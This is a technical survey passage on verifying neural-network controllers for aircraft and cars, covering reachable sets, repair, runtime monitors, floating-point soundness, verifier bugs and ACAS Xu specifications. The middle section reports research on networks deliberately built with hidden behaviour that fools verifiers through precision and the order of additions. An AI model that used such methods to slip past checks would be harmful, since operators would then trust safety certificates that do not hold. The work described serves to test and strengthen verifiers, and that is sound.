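In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) plan a path for a simple car model and compute a chain of zonotopes along it, starting from the target. For every state in one zonotope, there is a permitted command that takes the car into the next one toward the target under any disturbance within the limits. They then train a network to issue such commands.

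The sets guarantee that a suitable command exists but not that the network chooses it. Xu and colleagues say that their controller has no formal safety guarantee, and they consider reachability analysis impractical over so many steps. Instead, they simulated 1,000 runs from each of three starting regions. All of the runs succeeded, and from this they derive 99.9% confidence that a further run will also succeed. That figure holds only if new runs come from the same random distribution as the tests, with disturbances that are independent from step to step, so it does not cover a steady crosswind.

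The chain of zonotopes might make a real proof easier than they suggest. If a verifier proved separately for each zonotope that the network always steers the car from anywhere in that zonotope into the next one, the whole run would be safe by induction, as with an invariant set.

### Repairing a network

When the verifier finds a counterexample, full retraining may be unnecessary. Suppose a new version of the command limiter computes

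y = ReLU(x) − 0.7 · ReLU(x − 1).

At x = 2 the output is 2 − 0.7 = 1.3, which exceeds the limit of 1.2. One can try to repair the network by changing only the last layer. Call its two weights a and b, so that y = a · ReLU(x) − b · ReLU(x − 1). At x = 2 the neurons output 2 and 1, so the repaired network has to satisfy

2a − b ≤ 1.2.

Raising b from 0.7 to 0.8 while keeping a = 1 is enough to make the property hold. The output consists of straight segments that meet at x = 0 and x = 1, so its maximum must occur at -1, 0, 1 or 2. The outputs at those points are 0, 0, 1 and 1.2, which proves the property for the whole range.

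Such conditions are linear in the last layer's weights, so a standard optimisation program can look for the smallest change that satisfies all of them. But in a large network the number of straight pieces can grow exponentially. Repairing only the counterexamples found so far is easier but does not prove the property for other inputs. Any repair can also change outputs that were already right. In the example, the repair lowers every output for x above 1, so the engineer must recheck the network's other properties.

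Engineers can also feed the counterexamples back into training. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) describes Trainify, a framework that repeatedly retrains a controller in this way to enlarge the set of states that are easy to verify. Chaudhury and colleagues object that it is not obvious which points to add in each round, or how many.

Neither method helps directly with an undecided result, because there is no counterexample to remove.

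### Overriding the network

If the proof still fails, engineers can add a simpler controller that takes over when necessary, an arrangement often called *runtime assurance*. The safety argument then depends on this fallback and on the rule for switching to it.

The control envelope for the two cars in the previous section can serve as such a rule. Before each one-second period, a monitor checks whether the network's command would leave enough distance to brake. If not, it replaces the command with full braking. In the earlier example with a 15-metre gap, where the envelope rules out coasting, full braking leaves a gap of 7.5 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second after one second. The car then needs only 2.5 metres to brake.

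The envelope's proof covers any command that passes the monitor's check, so the engineer doesn't need to prove anything about the network. The monitor is a few lines of ordinary arithmetic, which a tool such as Astrée can analyze for run-time errors. But the proof depends on accurate measurements and on its model of the front car.

This method requires a fallback that is safe to use in every state where the monitor might trigger it. Braking usually works for a car, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Frequent overrides can also make the controller useless, even if they keep the vehicle safe.

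Where no envelope exists, engineers could allow the network to act only in regions where the verifier has found a proof. They could also run a fast verifier during operation and switch to the fallback whenever it cannot prove that the next few seconds are safe. Chaudhury and colleagues want controllers that can be verified quickly, partly so that they can be checked during operation, when obstacles and other requirements may change. A false alarm would then trigger the fallback unnecessarily instead of creating work for an engineer. The verifier would also have to finish within the time available for each decision, which may be a fraction of a second.

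### What carries over to the next network

Retraining a network can replace some of the work that engineers at Airbus did to investigate alarms. Nobody has to find out why the bounds were loose, because training adjusts the weights to tighten them. But the new network may behave differently anywhere, so engineers have to verify every property again, whereas refinements such as Astrée's filter domains kept working on other programs of the same family.

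The closest equivalent for networks is a reusable training recipe, though even that may need adjusting for each task. Kaulen and colleagues found that a longer phase of gradually increasing the permitted change improved SABR on CIFAR-10, while a shorter one improved it on TinyImageNet. They needed 300 training runs per method and task to find the best settings.

After a small change to the weights, parts of the old proof may still be useful. The proof for the command limiter's first version had two cases, x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0. These cover all inputs whatever the weights are, so the verifier can keep them and recompute only the bounds. For the repaired version, the recomputed bounds are 0 and 1.2, which prove the property again without a new search. As with Astrée's saved list of useful octagon packs, an outdated list of cases can waste time but cannot make the result unsound. After training from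 scratch, though, neuron 12 may do something unrelated to what it did before, and the old cases may be no better than random ones.

A proof can also cover future versions of a network. In the example, the same two cases prove the property for every b between 0.8 and 1, so the designer may choose any value in that range without another proof. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) applies this idea to whole networks by giving each weight an interval and computing bounds that hold for every combination of weights in those intervals. Any update that keeps the weights within their intervals preserves the guarantee.

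The weight intervals have to be narrow, because uncertain weights loosen the bounds further in every layer. If a signal between 0 and 1 passes through ten neurons in a row, each with a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, the upper bound grows to 2.6. Narrow intervals may leave room for small corrections to a network already in use, but a network trained from scratch would almost certainly fall outside them.

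## Does a proof about a network hold for the code that runs?

Most network verifiers treat a network as a formula over the real numbers. The vehicle runs a program that stores numbers with limited digits, so almost every operation rounds its result. A proof about the formula applies to the program only if somebody also bounds the difference between the two. Avionics engineers face the same problem with ordinary control code and use several tools that each cover a different part of it.

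### From C source to the processor

Blanchet and colleagues define Astrée's concrete semantics for a particular machine, including the sizes of its number types, the rounding of floating-point operations, and some orders of evaluation that the C standard leaves open. Astrée also calculates in floating point, so it has to allow for its own rounding. It rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up to the next number the computer can store.

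These bounds can rule out an overflow, but they don't show how accurate a result is. A value that stays in [-100, 100] can still be off by 5. CEA-List, which developed PyRAT, also developed Fluctuat, an analyser that tracks how rounding errors spread through a C program. *Towards an Industrial Use of FLUCTUAT on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* (Delmas, Goubault and colleagues, 2009) describes the usual mix of testing and manual analysis as costly and error-prone. Airbus wanted Fluctuat to automate part of that work for some control programs.

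Both tools analyse source code, but the processor runs a binary. The CompCert compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that the binary behaves as the source does, provided the source has no undefined behaviour, such as division by zero. Urban and Miné explain that Astrée establishes this condition, and that CompCert then ensures that the properties proved about the source also hold for the binary. Frama-C, which proves specifications of individual functions, also relies on Astrée to rule out invalid pointers and overflows.

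The program must also finish each pass through its main loop before the next clock tick. Astrée does not check this. A separate analyser, aiT, computes an upper bound on the running time from the binary, and StackAnalyzer does the same for stack memory.

### Why the order of additions matters

A single-precision number has 24 binary digits. Between 2²⁴ (16,777,216) and 2²⁵ it can represent only even whole numbers, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again under the usual rounding rule. The same three numbers can therefore have two different sums:

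| Order of calculation | Single-precision result | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ | 0 | [0, 2] |
| (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 | 1 | [1, 1] |

Both intervals contain the exact sum, 1, so both are sound for real arithmetic. But if the verifier uses the second order and the deployed program uses the first, the program outputs 0, which lies outside the verifier's interval.

C code normally fixes the order of additions, but in neural-network libraries the order may depend on the processor, the software version or the number of inputs handled at once. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes *theoretical soundness*, which concerns the exact result, from *practical soundness*, which covers every result the deployed program can produce.

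Earlier attacks had exploited rounding. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that verifiers could certify an input as robust even though the network, running in floating point, classified a nearby input differently. They searched for inputs almost exactly at the edge of the certified distance. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that exploited numerical errors inside the verifier.

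Szász and colleagues added hidden behaviour to a network that recognises handwritten digits, so that its answers would change in deployment environments that used certain precisions or orders of addition. In one case, the network ran on a graphics processor and classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% one at a time.

They then ran ten verifier configurations, including versions of CROWN, DeepPoly and DeepZ, on 100 images per network. A configuration passed if it certified none of the images.

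| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| Different precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest test | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, intermediate test | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest test | 0 of 10 |

The hardest network never misbehaved in any of the eight environments tested. That result shows a gap in the verifiers' guarantee, but it does not show that an ordinary installation would run into it. All of these networks were deliberately built to deceive a verifier.

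### Ordinary networks and manipulated ones

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding also matters for networks nobody has manipulated. The certifier uses a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Suppose the correct class scores 2 points more than its nearest rival, and this margin can change by at most 5 points for each unit of distance the input moves. If the input moves by at most 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the answer cannot change.

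The certifier calculated with exact fractions and had a formal proof of correctness, but the proof assumed that the network also calculated with exact fractions. Murray found false certificates for all three ordinary image classifiers, though only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the distances normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found none.

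Murray then changed the weights to make rounding errors about a million times larger, while hardly changing the network's behaviour in exact arithmetic. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the search refuted 24 of its 9,549 certificates. It refuted 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates for the other two classifiers. These are minimum figures, since the search can miss counterexamples.

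So rounding made little practical difference to the ordinary networks, but a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't distinguish them from the manipulated ones. A company that buys a finished network has more reason to worry about this than one that trains its own.

Murray's remedy is to add a term to the test. If *m* is the margin, *L* the Lipschitz constant and *ε* the permitted distance, the new certifier requires

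m > Lε + E,

where *E* bounds the effect of rounding at every input within that distance. In the example above, *E* has to be less than 0.5.

The table shows, for each method, the percentage of test images that were both classified correctly and certified. DeepPoly is one of the few other methods that can account for the network's rounding. Its figures come from a version that Murray modified to count only part of the rounding, so its true losses would be larger. The two methods measure distance differently, so the useful comparison is between the two columns for each method.

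| Images | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, single precision | DeepPoly, exact arithmetic | DeepPoly, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.4 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 3.0 |
| EMNIST, balanced classes | 71.3 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 0.7 |

In double precision, neither method lost any certificates. That suggests a simple remedy for small controllers, which can often run fast enough even with the slower arithmetic. Murray's theory has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that produced these results does not.

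### Wrong answers in the competitions

A verifier can also have an ordinary bug. VNN-COMP's organisers count an answer as wrong if a tool reports a violation without a valid counterexample, or claims a proof that another tool's counterexample refutes. These are the totals for the seven tools that completed the regular track in both 2025 and 2026:

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, small tolerance | 2026 |
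|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 competition twice because the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. The second time, they accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by up to a millionth, which refuted more of the claimed proofs. Most of these proofs came from SobolBox. It only samples the network's outputs, and its developer describes its proofs as unsound.

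Among the newcomers in 2026, Agate had 955 wrong answers, SuperSimple 14 and ACT 10. A last-minute bug in the code that wrote Agate's counterexamples contributed to its total. The other tools together had 180 wrong answers, compared with about 24,000 accepted ones. That is less than 1%, but a safety case may depend on a single answer, and the count includes only detected errors.

Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance can make two contradictory answers correct, because one tool may prove the original property while another finds a violation of the slightly relaxed one. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to satisfy the input limits exactly. The organisers run it through one fixed version of the software and use it to refute another tool's proof only if the output clearly violates the property without any tolerance. This makes the scoring reproducible, but that run also rounds its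 results.

The doubt about ACT's proofs on the vision transformers has a precedent. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these proofs turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark to catch such errors. They trained 26 networks to give wrong answers at chosen inputs but to resist the usual attacks everywhere else. The resulting 206 hidden counterexamples exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. They also mixed in ordinary instances so that developers could not assume every property was false.

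### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output a proof for a separate, simpler program to check. For the command limiter y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) from the previous section, a proof that y ≤ 1.2 could consist of two cases:

- If x ≤ 0, the first term is 0 and the second subtracts something that is at least 0, so y ≤ 0.
- If x ≥ 0, the first term is x and the second subtracts at least x − 1, so y ≤ 1.

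The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that each inequality follows. It does this without relying on the verifier's search, so a bug in that search cannot make a false proof pass. For a large network the list of cases can be very long, but checking it still takes less work than finding it.

Some verifiers already produce such proof certificates, which guard against bugs in the verifier but do not cover rounding in the deployed network unless the checker also models it. Murray's false certificates came from a certifier that was itself formally verified.

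### Analysing the network's code

Airbus analyses the C program instead of a formula. Analysing a network's C code in the same way would cover both rounding and programming errors. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The researchers knew the right answer for each program in advance.

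On average, the tools gave correct verdicts for 11% of the programs, incorrect verdicts for 3%, and no verdict for the rest. Supplying code for mathematical functions such as tanh made little difference. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

One of the test programs shows how rounding can break a simple property. The activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. But in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. Similarly, a controller proved to always brake harder at higher speeds could, when its code runs, brake very slightly less at a higher speed.

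### Leaving room for error in the control loop

A tiny error can still matter if the safety proof has no margin, as with the loosest lines in the earlier example u = −0.5x.

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives an example in which the controller itself has no margin for error. A robot is p metres from a wall and can only move towards it or stop. It chooses a speed v for the next T seconds, and its control envelope permits any v for which p − Tv ≥ 0. In exact arithmetic this is safe forever. But when the robot touches the wall, v must be exactly 0, and any positive error causes a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because repeated errors can still push the robot forward.

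The solution is to let the robot reverse and to require

p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0,

where δ is the largest possible error in the speed. With T = 1 second and δ = 0.01 metres per second, a robot 0.005 metres from the wall must command a reverse speed of at least 0.005 metres per second.

Teuber and colleagues extend VerSAILLE, the method for checking a network against a control envelope, to account for rounding errors. They first check that the envelope leaves room for an error of up to δ. An ordinary real-number verifier then proves that the network stays safe for every error within that limit. Finally, the tool Daisy generates code whose rounding error is at most δ. If all three steps succeed, the safety proof holds for unlimited time and covers the generated code's arithmetic as well as the physics model.

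They applied the method to two cruise controllers and a collision-avoidance system. One cruise-control envelope, which earlier work had proved safe in exact arithmetic, could not tolerate output errors, so they had to modify it.

Daisy's code uses *fixed-point* numbers, which are integers with an agreed position for the binary point. Cutting off a result after ten binary places causes an error of at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. Integer sums are the same in any order as long as none overflows, so fixed-point code also avoids the problem of reordered additions.

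Many deployed networks are *quantised*, meaning they store their weights and signals as short integers to save time and memory. Teuber and colleagues note that verifying such networks exactly is PSPACE-hard, and PSPACE-hard problems are thought to be even harder than NP-complete ones. They instead prove a property of the real-valued network with some margin and then bound how far the integer version can differ.

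### Which gaps are still open?

For a small controller on an ordinary processor, the remaining work is mostly engineering. Developers can keep additions in a fixed order, use double precision or fixed-point numbers, and prove the property with enough margin to cover rounding errors. Existing tools handle each of these steps separately, and a compiler such as CompCert can preserve the proved property in the binary.

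An unknown order of additions is harder, but may be manageable. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard. A verifier doesn't necessarily need that order, though. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the error of adding n numbers, in any order, to about

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is the largest relative rounding error of one addition, about 0.00000006 in single precision. If a neuron adds 512 products whose absolute values total 10, the error is at most about 0.0003. For the sum of 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ the limit is about 4, which is loose but covers both possible results. The difficulty is that these allowances accumulate from layer to layer, and on hard tasks such as CIFAR-10 they can use up the available margin.

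Verifying large networks on specialised hardware remains an open problem. Graphics processors may combine operations, replace very small numbers with zero, or use 16-bit and 8-bit formats. A verifier needs an accurate description of this behaviour, which a software update may change. Murray's certifier could not certify any image in 16-bit arithmetic. Szász and colleagues think practical soundness will require strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed and known order of operations.

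### Fixed paths and predictable timing

In some ways, network code is easier to analyse than flight-control code. A feed-forward network runs through the same layers for every input, needs no pointers into changing data structures, and can allocate all its memory in advance. Its loops run a fixed number of times, so checking array accesses is simple. Bounds on the neurons' values can rule out overflow.

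This also makes running time easier to bound. The ARCH-COMP quadrotor controller performs about 9,000 multiplications whatever the aircraft is doing. In ordinary code, the longest path may depend on a rare combination of conditions that aiT must account for. Daisy also works best on code without branches or loops, and a small network can be written that way. Teuber and colleagues compiled their controllers for programmable chips and measured the running time in machine cycles. Running time on a shared graphics processor is less predictable because other programs may delay the network.

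## What is there to prove when nobody specified the network's behaviour?

A verifier can only prove a property that somebody has stated. For neural networks this raises a doubt about the whole enterprise, which one can set out in four steps:

1. Astrée needed no written specification, because the C standard and coding rules define run-time errors.
2. A ReLU network written in C satisfies those rules almost automatically.
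3. A useful proof about the network therefore needs a property from somewhere else.
4. Engineers often train a network because nobody could write that property down.

The first three steps are close to the truth. The fourth is true of some networks, but the best-known examples in aviation are exceptions.

### What the C standard settles

Blanchet and colleagues note that "failure" is hard to define without a formal specification. They therefore chose to prove the absence of run-time errors, which every specification of critical software requires. The resulting conditions are "automatically extractable from the source code".

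People still had to supply a little information: input ranges, a maximum operating time, and how to treat integer overflow. Many processors let an integer that grows too large wrap around to the other end of its range, and some programs rely on this. The users of this analyser regarded wraparound as an error, so the analyser raises an alarm for it.

The block diagrams behind the programs described their intended behaviour, but the analyser did not use them. The proof did not establish whether the diagrams described a good controller. Control engineers could examine that separately, but a trained network has no such diagram for them to examine.

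The second step also holds up well. A ReLU network never divides, and its array accesses are simple to check, as the previous section explained. That leaves overflow, which even very loose bounds can rule out. Suppose the inputs lie in [-1, 1], every weight and constant lies in [-10, 10], and each layer has 50 neurons. The largest possible value then grows by a factor of about 500 per layer. After seven layers it is about 8 × 10¹⁸, far below the single-precision limit of 3.4 × 10³⁸.

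There are exceptions. Softmax divides, a sigmoid computes an exponential that can overflow, and the code that prepares the inputs can contain ordinary bugs. Running Astrée on all of this is worthwhile, but a network with random weights would pass as easily as a trained one. The third step follows, since a proof that doesn't depend on what the network learned cannot show that it learned the right thing.

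### Local robustness

The most popular substitute is local robustness, which is almost as easy to state as the absence of run-time errors. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for x and for every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. To specify this property, an engineer needs only an example input and a value for δ.

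But a network that gives the same answer to every input is robust everywhere, for every δ. A perfect controller can also fail to have the property, because any controller that changes its answer has inputs close to the point of change.

Katz and colleagues tested a collision-avoidance network at five arbitrary inputs. At one, the network's answer could change within a distance of 0.05 but not within 0.025. This result doesn't show whether the original answer was right, or whether it should change nearby. They conclude that engineers will have to set an acceptable distance for each input, which again requires some idea of the intended behaviour.

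Boeing's networks show how little a robustness proof can cover. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, checked two of them with the verifier Venus. The first has about 100,000 neurons and labels what it detects in a camera image as a vehicle, a person or a novel object. Its overall error rate was 30%. The researchers picked 20 images that it classified correctly and gave Venus two hours for each:

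| Permitted change per colour value | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

On the usual 0-to-1 colour scale, neighbouring values in an 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart. If the network uses that scale, no other 8-bit image lies within 0.0001 or even 0.001 of the original. Each of the 26 proofs would then cover only one image that an ordinary camera could produce, and running the network once would have been enough to check it. The proofs also don't cover the 30% of images that the network gets wrong.

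### From one input to all inputs

Urban and Miné think global robustness, which covers every input, suits safety-critical systems better. It must be defined carefully, because if the network's answer had to stay the same whenever any input moved by δ or less, only a constant network would qualify. If two inputs had different answers, you could get from one to the other in steps smaller than δ, and the answer would have to change during one of those steps.

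Katz and colleagues therefore apply the condition to the scores behind the answer. For every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂ that differ by at most δ in each coordinate, each score may differ by at most ε:

|N(x₁) − N(x₂)| ≤ ε.

This rules out sudden jumps anywhere in the input space while letting the scores change gradually, so the best answer can change too. But a constant network still passes, as does one with smooth scores that favour the wrong action.

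The proof is also harder because the verifier has to compare two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs are no longer confined to a small region. In 2017 Katz and colleagues could do this only for small networks.

### The table behind ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose networks appeared in earlier sections, belongs to a newer family than TCAS, which large commercial aircraft must carry. Its designers formulated collision avoidance as an optimisation problem that weighs the risk of a collision against unnecessary alerts. The solution is a large table of scores.

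The table scores five advisories for each situation, and the lowest score is best. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can keep its course. The other four are weak turns (1.5 degrees per second) and strong turns (3 degrees per second) to the left or right. Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

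The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes as too much for current avionics. The paper's networks, trained to approximate the table's scores, performed as well as the table in simulations. The version that Katz and colleagues verified has 45 networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Together they need less than 3 megabytes.

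These networks were trained to save memory, not because the task was impossible to specify. The table gives the intended output for every situation it covers, so the fourth step of the argument does not apply to these networks.

An obvious property to prove is that each network score N differs from the table score T by at most some e. This would limit the harm from a wrong choice. If the network chooses advisory a although the table prefers b, then N(a) ≤ N(b), and therefore

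T(a) ≤ N(a) + e ≤ N(b) + e ≤ T(b) + 2e.

The chosen advisory is thus at most 2e worse than the best one, by the table's scores. Urban and Miné recommend this type of check whenever an exact reference model exists, to bound the worst deviation from it.

No verifier is needed at the table's own grid points, because a computer can compare every score with the network's output. If each score takes four bytes, 2 gigabytes hold about 500 million of them. Between grid points, somebody has to decide what the right score is. Katz and colleagues note that the networks are continuous and can sometimes outperform the table, whose scores change in discrete steps. Requiring the networks to agree strictly with the table would penalise that improvement and preserve any mistakes in the table.

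### Ten rules in plain words

Katz and colleagues instead checked ten input-output rules. Property 3, for example, forbids the output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and coming towards the aircraft. It applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead and on a nearly opposite heading, and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more.

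Their verifier, Reluplex, extends a standard method for linear problems. It temporarily allows some ReLU equations to be violated and repairs them one at a time, splitting a neuron into its two cases only if five repairs fail to settle it. The times below exclude runs that hit the time limit. The last column is about a hypothetical network that always gives "clear of conflict" a score of 0 and everything else a score of 1.

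| Property | Result in 2017 | Hours | True of the constant network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out | 110 | Yes |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 | Yes |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | Proved for 42 | 7.8 | No |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, moving away: not "clear" | Proved for 42 | 3.5 | No |
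| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | Proved for 1 | 5.4 | No |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | Proved for 1 | 50 | Yes |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Timed out | | Yes |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear" or weak left | Violated by 1 | 11 | Yes |
| 9. Intruder near after a weak right: strong left | Proved for 1 | 28 | No |
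| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | Proved for 1 | 5.5 | Yes |

The completed checks took about ten days of computing. Urban and Miné report that Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, could verify each ACAS Xu benchmark within an hour. In Kaulen and colleagues' 2025 results, many single instances took between 1 and 100 seconds. Three tools solved the entire benchmark in 2026. Computing time is no longer an obstacle to checking these ten properties.

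The rules are weak. A system that never warned anybody would satisfy six of the ten, including the two that the real networks violated. The other four rule out such a system, but those four cover very few situations. Property 3, one of the four, applies to about one forty-millionth of the input range that property 7 covers.

Property 3 also applies too late to prevent many collisions. At those speeds the two aircraft meet in less than a second, and a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The rule does not specify which way to turn. It is a reasonable sanity check, but passing it is weak evidence that the system avoids collisions.

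Katz and colleagues leave that larger question to future work. They suggest combining their method with an earlier analysis that identified safe regions for a table-based ACAS X controller.

### Braking distance and the laws of physics

A network can also replace a slow calculation, and engineers then call it a surrogate. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* works through a toy example with 12 hidden neurons. The network takes the aircraft's weight and speed, and the temperature, altitude, wind and runway slope, each scaled to [-1, 1]. It compares an estimated braking distance with the runway length and outputs "landing" or "go around".

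The first property is an input-output rule. For a runway length of 2,500, the network must output "landing" for every input in range. The score for "landing" has to exceed the score for "go around", so the analyser computes bounds on the difference:

| Abstract domain | Bounds on the difference | Rule proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | -6,171 to 5,000 | No |
| Symbolic expressions | -6,171 to 5,000 | No |
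| DeepPoly | -1,425 to 9,072 | No |
| Symbolic expressions and DeepPoly combined | 670 to 5,000 | Yes |

The combined analysis does better than either domain alone because the two exchange bounds at every neuron, and each improvement tightens the bounds in later layers. But the rule is good only if every such aircraft can stop within 2,500. Whoever writes the rule has to know that from another source, such as the calculation the network replaces.

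The second property is that changing only the altitude must not change the answer. It compares two runs, so no single run can violate it. For a runway length of 1,864, Urban finds a counterexample. With the weights printed on the slides, the estimated distance is 1,656 at the lowest altitude and about 1,864.2 at the highest, so the answer switches from "landing" to "go around".

That may well be correct. The air is thinner at higher altitudes and slows the aircraft less, so it needs more runway. The rule makes sense only if the permitted range of altitudes is too narrow to matter, and somebody who understands braking has to judge whether it is.

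A law of physics can be a safer choice of property. For instance, a faster aircraft should never need less runway if everything else stays the same. In symbols, N(x) ≤ N(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in speed and x′ is faster. Mathematicians call this *monotonicity*.

The toy network violates this law. With the other five inputs at 0, the estimated distance falls from 94.5 to 88.6 as the scaled speed rises from 0.30 to 0.35. This error makes no difference to the decision on a runway of 2,500. A surrogate that always estimated half the true distance would be far more dangerous, yet it would satisfy the law. Physical laws can reveal that a learned function has an implausible shape, but they rarely determine its scale.

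### Keeping aircraft apart

A control engineer might object that all these properties look for the specification in the wrong place. Nobody installs ACAS Xu to reproduce a table of scores. Its purpose is to keep aircraft apart, and the requirement fits on one line:

distance(t) > d at every time t,

where d is the smallest acceptable separation. This requirement is older than the network and applies to any controller, learned or not. A constant network can't satisfy it by accident, provided the starting situations include some in which the aircraft must turn.

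The objection is convincing for a controller whose surroundings engineers can model. The whole system has an intended semantics, even if nobody can say what each output of the network should be. The same is true of cruise control or a docking spacecraft. To use that intended semantics, the verifier has to analyse the closed loop, which brings the difficulties described earlier.

A one-line specification is still incomplete. It needs limits on what the intruder may do and a set of starting situations in which a collision is avoidable, which excludes most of those in property 3. It should also rule out needless manoeuvres, because a drone could keep its distance by circling over an empty field forever. People have to write all this down for each application, whereas one C standard applies to every C program.

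*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) concludes from a backward closed-loop analysis that the ACAS Xu networks are unsafe at system level. This is consistent with the simulations in which the networks did as well as the table, because simulations can miss rare encounters. The table may itself fail in some of those encounters, since its designers optimised it to make collisions less likely rather than impossible.

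### Why a reward is not a specification

Many controllers learn by trial and error from a *reward*, a number that measures how well each run went. The reward does not specify what the designers want. ACAS X shows why, since its table comes from the same kind of optimisation, with costs in place of rewards.

Suppose a controller loses 10,000 points for a collision and 1 for an alert. In some situation, staying silent leads to a collision once in 20,000 encounters, and an alert would remove the risk. The controller therefore loses 0.5 points on average by staying silent and 1 by alerting, so a controller that optimises its objective perfectly stays silent and violates the requirement to prevent every avoidable collision.

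A specification divides runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, while a reward lets good results in most runs compensate for a disaster in a few. Setting a minimum reward for every run turns the reward into a specification. If a run has at most 100 alerts, for example, a limit of 100 penalty points excludes exactly the runs with a collision. But "no collision" states the same requirement more simply, without needing the penalties at all.

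Designers also add terms to a reward just to help training, such as a small bonus for moving towards the goal. Nobody intends these terms as requirements, so a proof that a controller always collects the bonus would be of little interest.

### No formula for a runway in view

The argument is strongest for cameras, where engineers do train a network because nobody could write the function down. Each image from Boeing's object detector consists of 195,075 numbers, and no known formula picks out the combinations that show a vehicle. There is no known formula for "runway in view" either. People can label examples for the network to learn from, but those labels do not define the right answer for any other image.

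Researchers can at least describe changes that should not matter. If a colour value v runs from 0 to 1, a change of contrast by a factor c turns it into

0.5 + c(v − 0.5).

Varying the single number c between 0.8 and 1.2 produces a range of realistic images, most of which lie outside the tiny boxes in the earlier table. Kouvaros and colleagues mention work on contrast, colour saturation and rotation, and call for specifications that go beyond local robustness, especially for perception. These properties make robustness more realistic, but they still start from an image that a person has labelled, and a network that always gives the same output satisfies them all.

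A generative image model, like the one in the aircraft-taxiing benchmark, goes further. Call the generator G and its four inputs p for the aircraft's position, h for its heading, and z₁ and z₂ for the rest of the scene. If the network N is supposed to estimate the position, an engineer can now require

|N(G(p, h, z₁, z₂)) − p| ≤ e.

The generator defines the possible images and gives the correct answer for each, the two things that were missing. Verification then works well, as that benchmark's results showed.

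But the generator is itself a trained network without a specification. It misses some images that a real camera could deliver, and it might draw the runway slightly out of place. The controller could then be right about the image but wrong according to the formula. Engineers can compare only a finite sample of generated images with real ones. They are left with an unspecified generator instead of an unspecified controller, though the generator may be easier to test.

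### Is the counterexample an error?

Once engineers know that a real run can cause an Astrée alarm, the C standard makes that behaviour an error. A counterexample from a network verifier already shows real behaviour, at least if rounding does not change the result, but engineers must still judge whether that behaviour is wrong.

The judgement was easy for property 8 of ACAS Xu, because the network's advisory disagreed with the table and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. Katz and colleagues treated it as a fault in the network, to be corrected by retraining.

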